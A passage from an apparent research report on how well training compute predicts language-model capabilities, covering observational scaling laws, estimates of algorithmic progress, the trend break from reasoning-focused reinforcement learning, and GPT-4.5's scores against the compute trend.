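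This correction removes one source of scatter but doesn't account for better data or architectures, which are the main problem. After applying it, Pimpale and colleagues still found an error of about 12 points when they used compute to predict frontier performance. The correction also assumes that lower loss is what matters. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* argues that a small over-trained model can be the better choice if users let it attempt each question many times.

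### A separate efficiency for each family

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, let each family of models have its own relation between compute and ability. They collected 77 models from 21 families, with scores on eight benchmarks, and reduced the scores to three principal components that account for about 97 per cent of the variation. Their method then has two parts:

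1. Within a family, each component rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Each family has its own slope and starting point.
2. The score on a new task is a sigmoid of a weighted sum of the components. The weights are the same for all families.

The first part converts a model's ability into the compute that a reference family, Llama 2, would need to match it. Based on the researchers' fitted lines, a Qwen1.5 model trained with 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP is about as capable as a Llama 2 model trained with 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The second part doesn't involve compute, so a forecaster can fit it to every model with benchmark scores, including closed ones.

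The straight lines fit well within families, but a family typically has only three to five models, and a line through so few points often fits well. The slopes differ a lot between families. Tenfold more compute raises the first component by 0.52 in the Llama 2 family and by 0.13 in OPT, an older Meta family.

For the main test, the researchers fitted models with no more compute than Llama 2-7B and predicted the larger ones. They used four BIG-Bench tasks that others had described as emergent. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the cut-off to a quarter of that compute, because too many of the fitted models already scored near 100 per cent. The RMSE on the larger models, in percentage points, was:

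| Task | Predicted from training compute | Predicted from the components |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

The researchers also published their curves in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1-405B. They report that the curves still fit.

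These results show that raw compute predicts poorly across model families. The last column uses the large models' own scores on the eight benchmarks, which nobody has until the models exist, so it isn't a forecast in the same sense as the middle column.

Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of tasks for AI agents, AgentBench and AgentBoard, without using compute figures, because the developers hadn't published any. They held out the top tenth of the models, which meant GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. They fitted the weaker models and predicted the held-out scores from results on ordinary benchmarks such as MMLU and HumanEval, with errors of about 1.5 points on AgentBench and 6 on AgentBoard. The fitted models scored more than 10 points below the held-out ones, so the predictions did extrapolate to higher ability.

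Pimpale and colleagues object that a forecaster can use such methods only after testing models from the new family. If the forecaster extends an old family's trend to more compute, the forecast misses any improvement between families and comes out too low. Ruan and colleagues partly accept this and say that their method mainly suits studying post-training and doesn't carry over directly to pre-training.

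*Sloth* (Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) reduces the requirement to one tested model per family. It assumes that all families gain from parameters and tokens at the same rate and differ only in a constant that reflects their efficiency. A developer can estimate that constant by testing the smallest member of a family, then use it to predict the larger ones. On data from 30 families, this was often more accurate than fitting compute alone. The paper also found that scores on tests such as GPQA and MATH depend mostly on parameter count and only a little on tokens, which is another reason compute is an imperfect input.

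Sloth is useful to a company that trains small models before a large one. It is less useful to outsiders, who may get access to the small model on the same day as the large one, or later. If the company distilled the small model from the large one, the constant will be too high.

### Effective compute

The last remedy is to use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods. If improved methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, a run of 10^25 FLOP this year is equivalent to a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP with last year's methods.

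If compute needs fall by a factor of g each year, the score formula becomes

score = a + b × log10(C × g^t),

which is the earlier formula with c = b × log10(g). In the invented example, where b and c are both 5, g is 10. That is also Ho's best guess in the newsletter for the actual rate, with an 80 per cent chance that it lies between 2 and 50.

Suppose a forecaster knows only that frontier scores rise 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute, while compute grows fivefold a year. The table shows what each value of g would imply.

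| Yearly efficiency factor, g | Gain from 10 times the compute, same day | Gain from one year at the same compute | Gain from 5 times the compute, one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.4 | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 8.4 |
| 50 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 8.4 |

The forecast for a model that keeps to the trend is the same in every row, whatever the value of g. For a model that leaves the trend, such as a tenfold larger model released the same day, the gain could be anywhere from 3.5 to 8.4 points, depending on g. Effective compute is therefore only as useful as the estimate of g, and a forecaster who uses a single g for all developers faces Whitfill's objection again.

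### Estimates of the rate

Most discussions start from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which uses more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard text collections, Wikitext and Penn Treebank. The compute needed for a given result halved about every 8 months (95 per cent interval 5 to 14 months), which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year (1.8 to 5.3).

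Later estimates are mostly similar or higher:

- *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers a factor of about 3 a year from the falling price of using open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed about 4 a year in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay that compares several estimates.
- The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues gives about 6 a year, with a range of 1 to 50.
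- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from a nonprofit that works on AI risk, combines compute estimates with an index of benchmark scores and gets about 60.

The first three sources measure different things, so their rough agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Amodei's figure is a guess, and the price estimate is for running models, not training them.

The 2024 estimate could also be far too high. It implies that loss falls much more slowly with data than in controlled experiments, with an exponent of about 0.04 compared with 0.37 in the experiments. Whitfill calculates that this gap could have inflated the estimated rate of progress about ninefold, in which case compute needs would halve every six years. He calls this a first pass because the two kinds of study differ in other ways. Ho, who led the 2024 study, describes the criticism in the newsletter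 as potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

Part of the spread comes from the formula for the yearly factor, 10^(c/b), where c is the points that methods add each year and b is the points that tenfold compute adds. The factor is very sensitive to b. If c is 5 and b is 8, the factor is about 4, but if b is 3, it is 46. In the 2025 study, the factor was 4 with the slope (b) of the Llama 2 family and 20 with that of Llama 3.1. The researchers don't know why the Llama 3.1 slope is so low.

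Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on which models are compared. MIRI's post tracks the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far. These include the most efficient models of their time, so the result describes how quickly others can catch up with a given level, not how quickly a typical developer improves. Comparing just two models can give absurd rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with a similar score and about a fifth of the compute, and Ho and colleagues point out that treating this as a monthly trend would imply a yearly improvement of 5^12, or over 200 million times.

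Better data also helps more on some benchmarks than on others. Developers now filter their training text heavily and write synthetic examples aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. This should improve scores on tests of those tasks more than it improves prediction of ordinary text. Ho and colleagues looked for such an effect by comparing benchmarks for which leading companies publish results with benchmarks for which they don't. Models did slightly better on the first group, by 0.12 units, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large.

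A simpler comparison supports a fast but not extreme rate of algorithmic progress. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but scored much higher on MMLU. From this, Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. On the evidence so far, a forecaster can say with any confidence only that the improvement is several-fold a year.

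### Whether small-model gains carry over

All these calculations assume that a better method saves the same share of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters by changing one component at a time and measuring how much compute a model needed to reach a fixed loss.

Most changes cut the compute by less than half, and the savings overlapped. Multiplying the individual savings gives a factor of 21.7, but the measured combined saving was a factor of 7.9. When the researchers removed four post-2017 improvements from a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, its loss still fell with compute at almost the same rate. Such improvements seem to help larger models about as much as smaller ones, at least within the range tested.

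The Transformer's compute savings, by contrast, grew with scale. The LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one loss level and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the researchers estimate a 352-fold saving. They add a factor of 3.7 for the Chinchilla rule on splitting compute between model size and training data. That gain also grows with scale, because an earlier rule from 2020 worked well enough for small models but became increasingly wrong for large ones.

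By their estimate, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the progress up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. This means that some of what looks like steady progress over time comes from the same few methods giving larger gains as compute grows. For example, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers gets about 63 per cent more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but is always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer.

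If this pattern holds, better methods raise the line of scores against compute and also make it steeper, and forecast errors are largest for the models trained with the most compute. Suppose each year's methods raise the slope by 1 point per tenfold increase in compute and leave scores at 10^23 FLOP unchanged. A year of progress then adds 1 point at 10^24 FLOP and 3 points at 10^26. A forecaster who measured progress at 10^24 and assumed the same gain at 10^26 would underpredict frontier scores by 2 points for every year of the forecast.

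The evidence that newer methods help larger models more is indirect. Gundlach and colleagues covered only methods up to 2023 and extrapolated over at least four orders of magnitude from runs of at most about 10^18 FLOP. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues had too few models to test this properly, and its results show no clear pattern. Among models with similar compute, capability rose by 0.2 to 0.4 units a year around 2 × 10^25 FLOP and by 1.2 around 4 × 10^26, but the second figure comes from three models. However, the maths boundary that Zhang and colleagues measured moved mostly at high compute, as one would expect if newer methods help larger models more.

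Researchers could also miss such methods altogether. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post for Epoch AI, mainly examines whether the important advances need a lot of compute before anyone can see that they work. A method that does nothing for a small model, or makes it slightly worse, would fail the small experiments that most researchers can run. The companies with the most chips would be the most likely to find it, and outsiders who estimate progress from smaller open models would learn of it only when a frontier model scored higher than they had forecast.

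## Reinforcement learning for reasoning and the break in the trend

Better data and architectures let developers get more out of pre-training. Reasoning training also gave them a new way to use compute, and its returns were so different that curves fitted to older models no longer predicted the capabilities of newer ones. OpenAI released the first models trained this way, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and the other leading companies soon followed.

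### How reasoning training works

In reasoning training, a pre-trained model attempts each practice problem many times and software checks the answers. One run in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had 200 training steps, each using 512 problems with 16 attempts per problem.

An attempt earns 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The software then subtracts the average score for that problem. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt ends up with +0.75 and each wrong one with −0.25. The software adjusts the parameters to make the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every attempt ends up with zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Reasoning training therefore needs a base model that already succeeds occasionally.

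The run by Cheng and colleagues produced about 1.6 million attempts of at most 16,384 tokens each. Their model has 14 billion parameters, so at ten operations per parameter per token, the run comes to at most 3.8 × 10^21 FLOP. Pre-training the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model took about a hundred times as much compute.

### What the early models gained

In an essay, Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind compare GPT-4o with o1 at its high setting. Scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond and from 50 to 95 per cent on MATH Level 5. They estimate that o1's extra training took less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o, so both that assumption and the compute figure are best guesses.

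On Denain's trends, 10 per cent more compute should add about half a point on GPQA Diamond and 0.7 points on MATH Level 5. The actual gains were 29 and 45 points, which on those trends would take roughly 260 and 440 times the compute.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner case because the same model was tested before and after reinforcement learning. It scored 10 per cent on the 2024 AIME at the start and 71 per cent after 8,000 steps (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*).

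Estimates of how much compute this took differ widely. Epoch AI puts the reinforcement learning at a fifth of the base model's pre-training compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75 per cent of the pre-training chip-hours. The difference between chip-hours and FLOP doesn't explain the gap. Epoch AI assumes elsewhere that chips reach 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed in pre-training and only 5 to 20 per cent in reinforcement learning, so the share in FLOP should probably be below 3.75 per cent.

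Dollar costs give a similar result to chip-hours. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, training R1, the model DeepSeek released to the public, added 294,000 dollars to the roughly 6 million spent on the base model, or about 5 per cent. The lower share looks more likely, but even a fifth more compute would add only about a point on the old trends.

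### Why a little compute bought so much

One reason is that reinforcement learning started with almost no compute. If gains follow the logarithm of compute, increasing it from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the amount used for pre-training produces the same gain as increasing it from 10 to 100 per cent, with a thousandth of the additional compute.

Another reason is that developers trained on the kinds of problem that many benchmarks contain. Software can check answers in mathematics and programming, and forecasters rely heavily on both subjects to measure progress. The gains carry over to other subjects unevenly. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse.

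Longer answers probably account for the largest part of the gain. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the model it probably came from. At the same answer length, reasoning training raised the score on AIME problems only a little. But the trained model could make good use of answers about 30 times longer, and those added much more. The contributions of training and inference compute are hard to separate, because the older model couldn't have used the extra length well without the training.

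This makes a score's test conditions matter more than they used to. Ord finds that 100 times more inference compute often raises a reasoning model's score from about 20 to 80 per cent on a benchmark that depends on reasoning, although some models level off earlier. That is 30 points per tenfold increase, so doubling the length of a model's answers adds about 9 points. On Denain's GPQA Diamond trend, doubling training compute adds 3.6 points.

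### Epoch AI's test for a break

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures:

| Measure | What it covers | Forecasts start from | Evidence of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Many benchmarks combined | June 2024 | Strong |
| METR time horizon, as a logarithm | Length of task that AI agents complete half the time | January 2024 | Strong |
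| Mathematics index | MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, mock AIME and others | September 2024 | Strong |
| WeirdML V2 index | Writing machine-learning code in five attempts, without tools | January 2025 | None |

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a single straight line through all the models, which represents progress at a constant rate. Another used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a third could bend at a point chosen by the fitting procedure. The other five allowed progress to accelerate smoothly, from a slight upward curve to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

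They tested how well the curves forecast later models. They used an expanding window, as Pimpale and colleagues had, but added one observation at a time and measured the RMSE on models from the following six months. They had chosen this horizon in advance as the main one, and also tried the next release alone and horizons of three, nine and twelve months. To check whether the result depended on which models they included, they prepared the data in four ways, for example by keeping only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases from three companies.

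Across the three measures that accelerated, the best forecasts came from fitting two lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But on any single measure, some of the smoothly accelerating curves forecast about as well, so the study is good evidence that progress sped up and weaker evidence that it sped up in one step.

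The comparison also gives the separate lines the benefit of hindsight. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have drawn a line through reasoning models, because OpenAI released the first ones that September. The test shows that old and new models needed different lines once both existed, but not that anyone could have predicted the break.

WeirdML is an important exception. It gives a model few attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The three measures that sped up depend heavily on programming and mathematics, which developers did target. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the break, so the test might have missed a real change.

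### The size of the break

The two growth rates above, 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models, come from an Epoch AI update with data to September 2026. When o1-preview came out, the trend line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate. If the slower trend had continued, it would have reached about 144 in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5.

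The size of the jump varied between models. DeepSeek-V3 has an ECI of 133.1, and R1, which DeepSeek built on it and released less than a month later, has 139.7. GPT-4o's August 2024 version has 129.1 and o1 has 142.7, a gain about twice as large. The January 2025 thinking version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash is only about a point above the ordinary version from December 2024, though both values are uncertain by several points. Adding a fixed bonus for reasoning training would still leave large forecast errors for many models.

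### A trend over time is not a trend in compute

Both Epoch AI analyses plot capability against release date. A steeper line could mean that each unit of compute now brings more capability, that developers increased some kind of compute faster, or that they let models reason for longer. Epoch AI notes that these changes happened within a few months of each other, which makes their effects hard to separate.

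Progress per year sped up, but the return on each tenfold increase in compute may have fallen. According to the joint essay by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers, the compute used for reasoning training grew about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At tenfold every four months, reasoning compute grows a thousandfold in a year. Even if that growth caused all 14 points of yearly progress, each tenfold increase would have added less than 5 points. Under the old trend of 6 points a year, each tenfold increase in pre-training compute corresponded to about 9 points.

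The scores of OpenAI's models fit this. According to Khatri and colleagues, o3 used more than ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute as o1. Its ECI is 4.4 points higher, and some of that gain probably came from better methods. As a rough comparison for pre-training, the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 used about fifty times as much compute as the 8-billion-parameter version and scores 13.6 points higher, or about 8 points per tenfold increase in compute.

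OpenAI still gained more from a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning than it would have from adding the same compute to pre-training. In Ord's illustration, the step from o1 to o3 raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute, a 9 per cent increase. On the Llama slope, 9 per cent more pre-training would add about 0.3 points.

### How scores rise with reinforcement-learning compute

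Researchers have found fairly regular curves when they keep the recipe fixed. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study how the share of problems a model solves rises during reinforcement learning. They fitted this curve:

pass rate = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B).

R0 is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling and C is the compute spent so far. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

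A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a fit to 16,000 chip-hours held up to 45,000. These extrapolations are much shorter than the Pythia forecasts, which held over two orders of magnitude. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, so results on them are easier to forecast than results on an unrelated benchmark.

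Small changes to the training recipe affected the fitted ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52 to 61 per cent, so a forecaster who knew the compute but not the precision could be wrong by 9 percentage points. Some methods that looked better with little compute were worse with more.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fits a formula to models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The formula accurately predicted how efficiently a 72-billion-parameter model would learn from reinforcement learning on mathematics.

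Cheng and colleagues tried the harder test of predicting scores in other subjects. They compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler straight line, which adds the same number of points for each tenfold increase in compute. Both fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. They then continued two runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off, so the line overestimated its scores by a growing margin. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average of all benchmarks, but poor for some coding and planning tests.

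The curves disagreed after only a twofold extrapolation. Reinforcement learning may be less regular than pre-training because the model generates its own training examples, which change as it improves, whereas the text used for pre-training stays the same. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning in general, emphasizes this difference and argues that no scaling law holds for arbitrary training environments. A law could still hold for a particular company's mixture of problems, but the company would have to refit it whenever the mixture changed.

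### Ord's estimate, and a reply

Ord used charts that OpenAI published with o1 and o3. On the o1 chart, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised the AIME score from about 33 to 66 per cent, while a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised it from about 20 to 80 per cent. The gain from reinforcement learning was roughly half as large, so matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute. The o3 chart is consistent with this, as the score rose from 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement-learning compute.

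o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to match its performance, and o3 needs about three times as many as GPT-5. This is the expected gap if each model had ten times the reinforcement-learning compute of the one before, though Ord infers the tenfold increase for GPT-5 from the gap itself.

Ord also estimates that it would take a million times more reinforcement learning to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next, which used about 100 times the pre-training compute. This relies on earlier estimates that 100 times more training is worth 1,000 times more inference. Combined with a gain of 30 points per tenfold increase in inference, those estimates imply that ten times more pre-training would add about 45 points on AIME-like problems. Denain measured 17 points on MATH Level 5, and that figure includes the effect of better methods. The benchmarks differ, but such a large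 gap suggests that Ord's estimate is too high.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that longer answers bring much of the benefit, but calls the evidence for the 10,000 figure thin. Ord had to estimate slopes from a few points on charts whose details OpenAI hasn't published. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe improved more than twice as fast as a common older one, although at far smaller scales than o1's. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a tiny part of the total cost.

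Ord expected the period of large gains from relatively little compute to end soon. The first version of *How Well Does RL Scale?*, from October 2025, allowed for one more jump in reasoning ability from a further tenfold increase in RL compute, and the paper a month later allowed for one or two. In the Epoch AI data, the record ECI rose by 12 points between October 2025 and June 2026, so the slowdown had not appeared by then. Better algorithms, larger base models or longer answers could have produced that gain, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

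The disagreement also matters for forecasts that use training compute alone. If most of the gain comes through inference, a model's score also depends on how much inference it uses, and the amount needed for a given score changes quickly. According to Epoch AI's reply, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million that December.

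Increasing model size doesn't seem to bring the same saving. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all distilled from R1, on simple tasks such as adding long lists of numbers. Larger models could handle longer lists, but they used about as many tokens as smaller ones to reach a correct answer. They therefore used more compute per answer, because each token passes through more parameters.

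### How large the share is now

The leading companies rarely disclose how much of a current model's training compute goes to reinforcement learning. Ord describes a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 that appears to show reinforcement learning at about the same size as pre-training. If the chart measures chip time, reinforcement learning's share of FLOP was probably smaller. At the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for chip speed, equal chip time would make reinforcement learning about a third of total FLOP. In late 2025 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hadn't quite reached parity between reinforcement learning and pre-training but were probably close.

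The clearest later case is Composer 1.5, a model from Cursor, a smaller developer of coding tools. Cursor disclosed that the model used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training its base, according to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the marketing firm Digital Applied. The post concludes that the same is true of frontier companies generally, and lists DeepSeek-R1 among its examples. R1 is a poor example, since even the higher estimate for R1-Zero is only a fifth. In January 2026, the analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) reported that the leading companies were concentrating on scaling reinforcement learning, but that doesn't show how they split compute between it and pre-training.

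A share of somewhere between a third and a half or more seems plausible for the largest 2026 models. No public figure confirms it.

### Adding unlike kinds of compute

Most databases record training compute as one total. If its parts, such as pretraining and reinforcement learning, have different returns, the total can predict capabilities poorly even when each part follows a regular curve.

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, and each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute then adds 15 points, about the slope of OpenAI's AIME charts. A forecaster who knows only the total training compute predicts gains from an old trend of 12 points per tenfold increase. The table gives the actual and forecast gains relative to a model with 10^22 FLOP of reinforcement learning.

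| Reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Total compute (FLOP) | Forecast gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 1.01 × 10^25 | 0.05 | 15 |
| 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 0.5 | 30 |
| 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 3.6 | 45 |
| 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 12.5 | 60 |
| 10^27 | 1.01 × 10^27 | 24 | 75 |

The score rises by 45 points while total training compute doubles. Two models with nearly the same total could therefore score 15 or 30 points apart, and no curve fitted to total compute could predict that difference.

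Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind make this argument in a joint essay, and they expect a plain sum of training compute to become a progressively worse guide to capability. They add that the usual total also leaves out some compute. For example, generating synthetic text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as its pre-training, and developers also train separate reward models to judge answers.

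In the lower rows of the table, however, reinforcement learning dominates, so total compute grows almost as fast as reinforcement learning compute. In the last step, the forecast rises by 11.5 points and the score by 15. A forecaster who refitted the line to such models would get a usable new slope, and the break would look like a one-time shift between two stable periods.

### Evidence for a new stable relation

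The best support for that view comes from *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, which studies both stages together. The researchers trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, where software can verify every move. They varied the compute in both stages and found that this formula described the results:

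score = f(pre-training loss) + g × log10(C_RL / C_ref).

C_RL is the reinforcement-learning compute, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The function f converts the model's loss after pre-training into its expected score at C_ref. The slope g is larger for models pre-trained on more text and slightly larger for bigger models.

Pre-training loss predicted the final score better as reinforcement learning compute (C_RL) rose from 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP, with the rank correlation strengthening from 0.93 to 0.99. The same pattern held across 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. Pre-training compute therefore still matters after reasoning training, because it sets both where the model starts and how fast it improves.

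Under the formula, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning grew with the total, from about 20 per cent for a 50-million-parameter model to 28 per cent for a 680-million-parameter one. If every developer followed such a rule, total compute would again be a good predictor of capabilities, because it would determine the compute for both pre-training and reinforcement learning. Total pre-training compute is a good predictor for the same reason when developers divide it optimally between parameters and tokens.

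However, frontier runs are about 100,000 times larger than the largest of these, and every chess move can be checked exactly. The straight-line trend also failed on easy puzzles, where strong models were close to the maximum score.

Researchers disagree about whether pre-training limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. Cheng and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning, their Qwen model used fewer distinct strategies per question than the base model (2.66 on average, compared with 3.24), but 12.7 per cent of its answers used a strategy absent from 16 attempts by the base model. The base model might have found some of these strategies with more attempts. In mathematics, the trained models usually did better than their base models with one attempt per problem but worse with 1,024, which suggests that reinforcement learning mostly made them more reliable at things the base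 models could already do. If that is generally true, pre-training compute should still help predict capabilities.

Meta says that its reinforcement learning now gives "smooth, predictable gains" and that its new methods match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute (Fortune, 2026). A company can predict its own next model from smaller ones even as its new methods change the relation between compute and capability that outside forecasters rely on.

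From 2024 to 2026, the ECI scores of thirteen record-setting reasoning models closely followed a straight line. That line plots scores against time, and the compute behind most of the models is unknown, so the trend is weaker evidence about how well compute predicts capabilities than it looks.

### Which reading fits better

The evidence suggests that total compute, summed over pretraining and reinforcement learning, became a worse predictor during the transition. o1 and R1-Zero improved far more than the old curves would predict, and small differences in a reinforcement-learning recipe can change scores by several points. A new relation could still form, and the chess results suggest that it would depend separately on the compute used in each stage. Outsiders would then need to know both the total and how it was split, and they know neither for most leading models.

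Even a stable mixture might not last. Epoch AI notes in its reply to Ord that much of the effort since o1 and o3 has gone into applying reinforcement learning to subjects beyond mathematics and programming. Each new subject starts from little training, so it could bring its own burst of gains that take little compute. The trend might then show a series of smaller breaks on different benchmarks, at dates that depend on what developers choose to train.

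The break also appeared in small models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model with about as much training compute as GPT-3, has an ECI of 136.8 in the Epoch AI data, while Llama 3.1-405B, trained with roughly 100 times as much, has 129.0. A curve fitted before September 2024 fails for both small and large reasoning models, so the break by itself is not evidence that the frontier is harder to predict. But developers of open models often publish enough information for a forecaster to fit a new curve, while the companies with the largest models mostly don't.

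## GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 against the compute trend

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. By outside estimates, GPT-4.5 used more training compute, so a forecast based on compute would have ranked it above GPT-5. But GPT-5 scores 12 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### How large GPT-4.5 was

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, and the usual estimate of ten times GPT-4's is a guess. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, a newsletter post from the model's launch, assumes five times the parameters and twice the data, while acknowledging that no released figures support this. But its own counts of active parameters, about 200 billion for GPT-4 and 600 billion for GPT-4.5, imply only six times the compute with twice the data. Meta's Llama 3.1 models gain about 8 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the difference between six and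 ten times the compute is nearly 2 points.

GPT-4's compute is also an estimate. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow calculates it in three ways. Reported parameter and token counts give about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, as do the reported number of chips and length of training. Multiplying GPT-3's compute by 100, OpenAI's usual step between generations, gives 3 × 10^25. Epoch AI's figure of 2.1 × 10^25 is in the same range, and ten times that puts GPT-4.5 at 2.1 × 10^26.

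### On trend, or a small gain

Many people called GPT-4.5 a disappointment. It did worse than o3-mini, a reasoning model that tmychow describes as 50 times cheaper, and within a month and a half of the launch OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5. The first version of OpenAI's safety document for the launch included the line "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", which OpenAI later removed. Interconnects reported no clear jump in measured capabilities, apart from large gains on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

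GPT-4.5 does better on the ECI, where it scores 137.6, higher than any earlier non-reasoning model. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126.2.

Those 11 points can support the view that pre-training stayed on trend. tmychow fitted benchmark scores to pre-training compute for eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months of each other, so their methods hardly differed. GPT-4.5 matched or beat the scores this fit predicted for its estimated compute. On the ECI, a line through the smallest and largest Llama 3.1 models predicts a score of about 135 at 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, 3 points below GPT-4.5's actual score.

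GPT-4.5's 11-point gain over GPT-4 looks small. Ten times the compute should have added 8 points, leaving 3.4 to come from almost two years of better methods. On the Llama slope, 3.4 points are equivalent to 2.7 times the compute, which implies that efficiency improved about 1.7-fold a year. Most estimates of algorithmic progress are threefold a year or more. At fourfold, the rate that tmychow assumes, GPT-4.5 should have scored almost 144.

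The two calculations disagree because one compares GPT-4.5 with Meta's models and the other compares it with GPT-4. GPT-4 scores within a point of the Llama line, although it came out 16 months before Llama 3.1-405B, so OpenAI's methods were well ahead of Meta's in 2023. GPT-4.5 therefore looks better against Meta's models than against GPT-4.

Two things weaken the case for a small gain. First, GPT-4's score is uncertain, with a 90 per cent interval of 120.8 to 130.1. GPT-4.5's score would fit an efficiency gain of almost fourfold a year if GPT-4's score were at the bottom of that interval, and no gain if it were at the top. Second, GPT-4.5 may have been trained too early to use the newest methods. Interconnects infers from its 2023 knowledge cutoff that OpenAI finished training it long before the launch.

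But smaller models had improved a lot in the meantime. According to tmychow, GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4. That Claude model scores 134.3, so better methods had brought a smaller model most of the way to GPT-4.5. Some of these models may have learned from larger ones, which their compute figures would not include. On balance, GPT-4.5 gained about as much as expected from its extra compute, and little from the methods that were improving other models.

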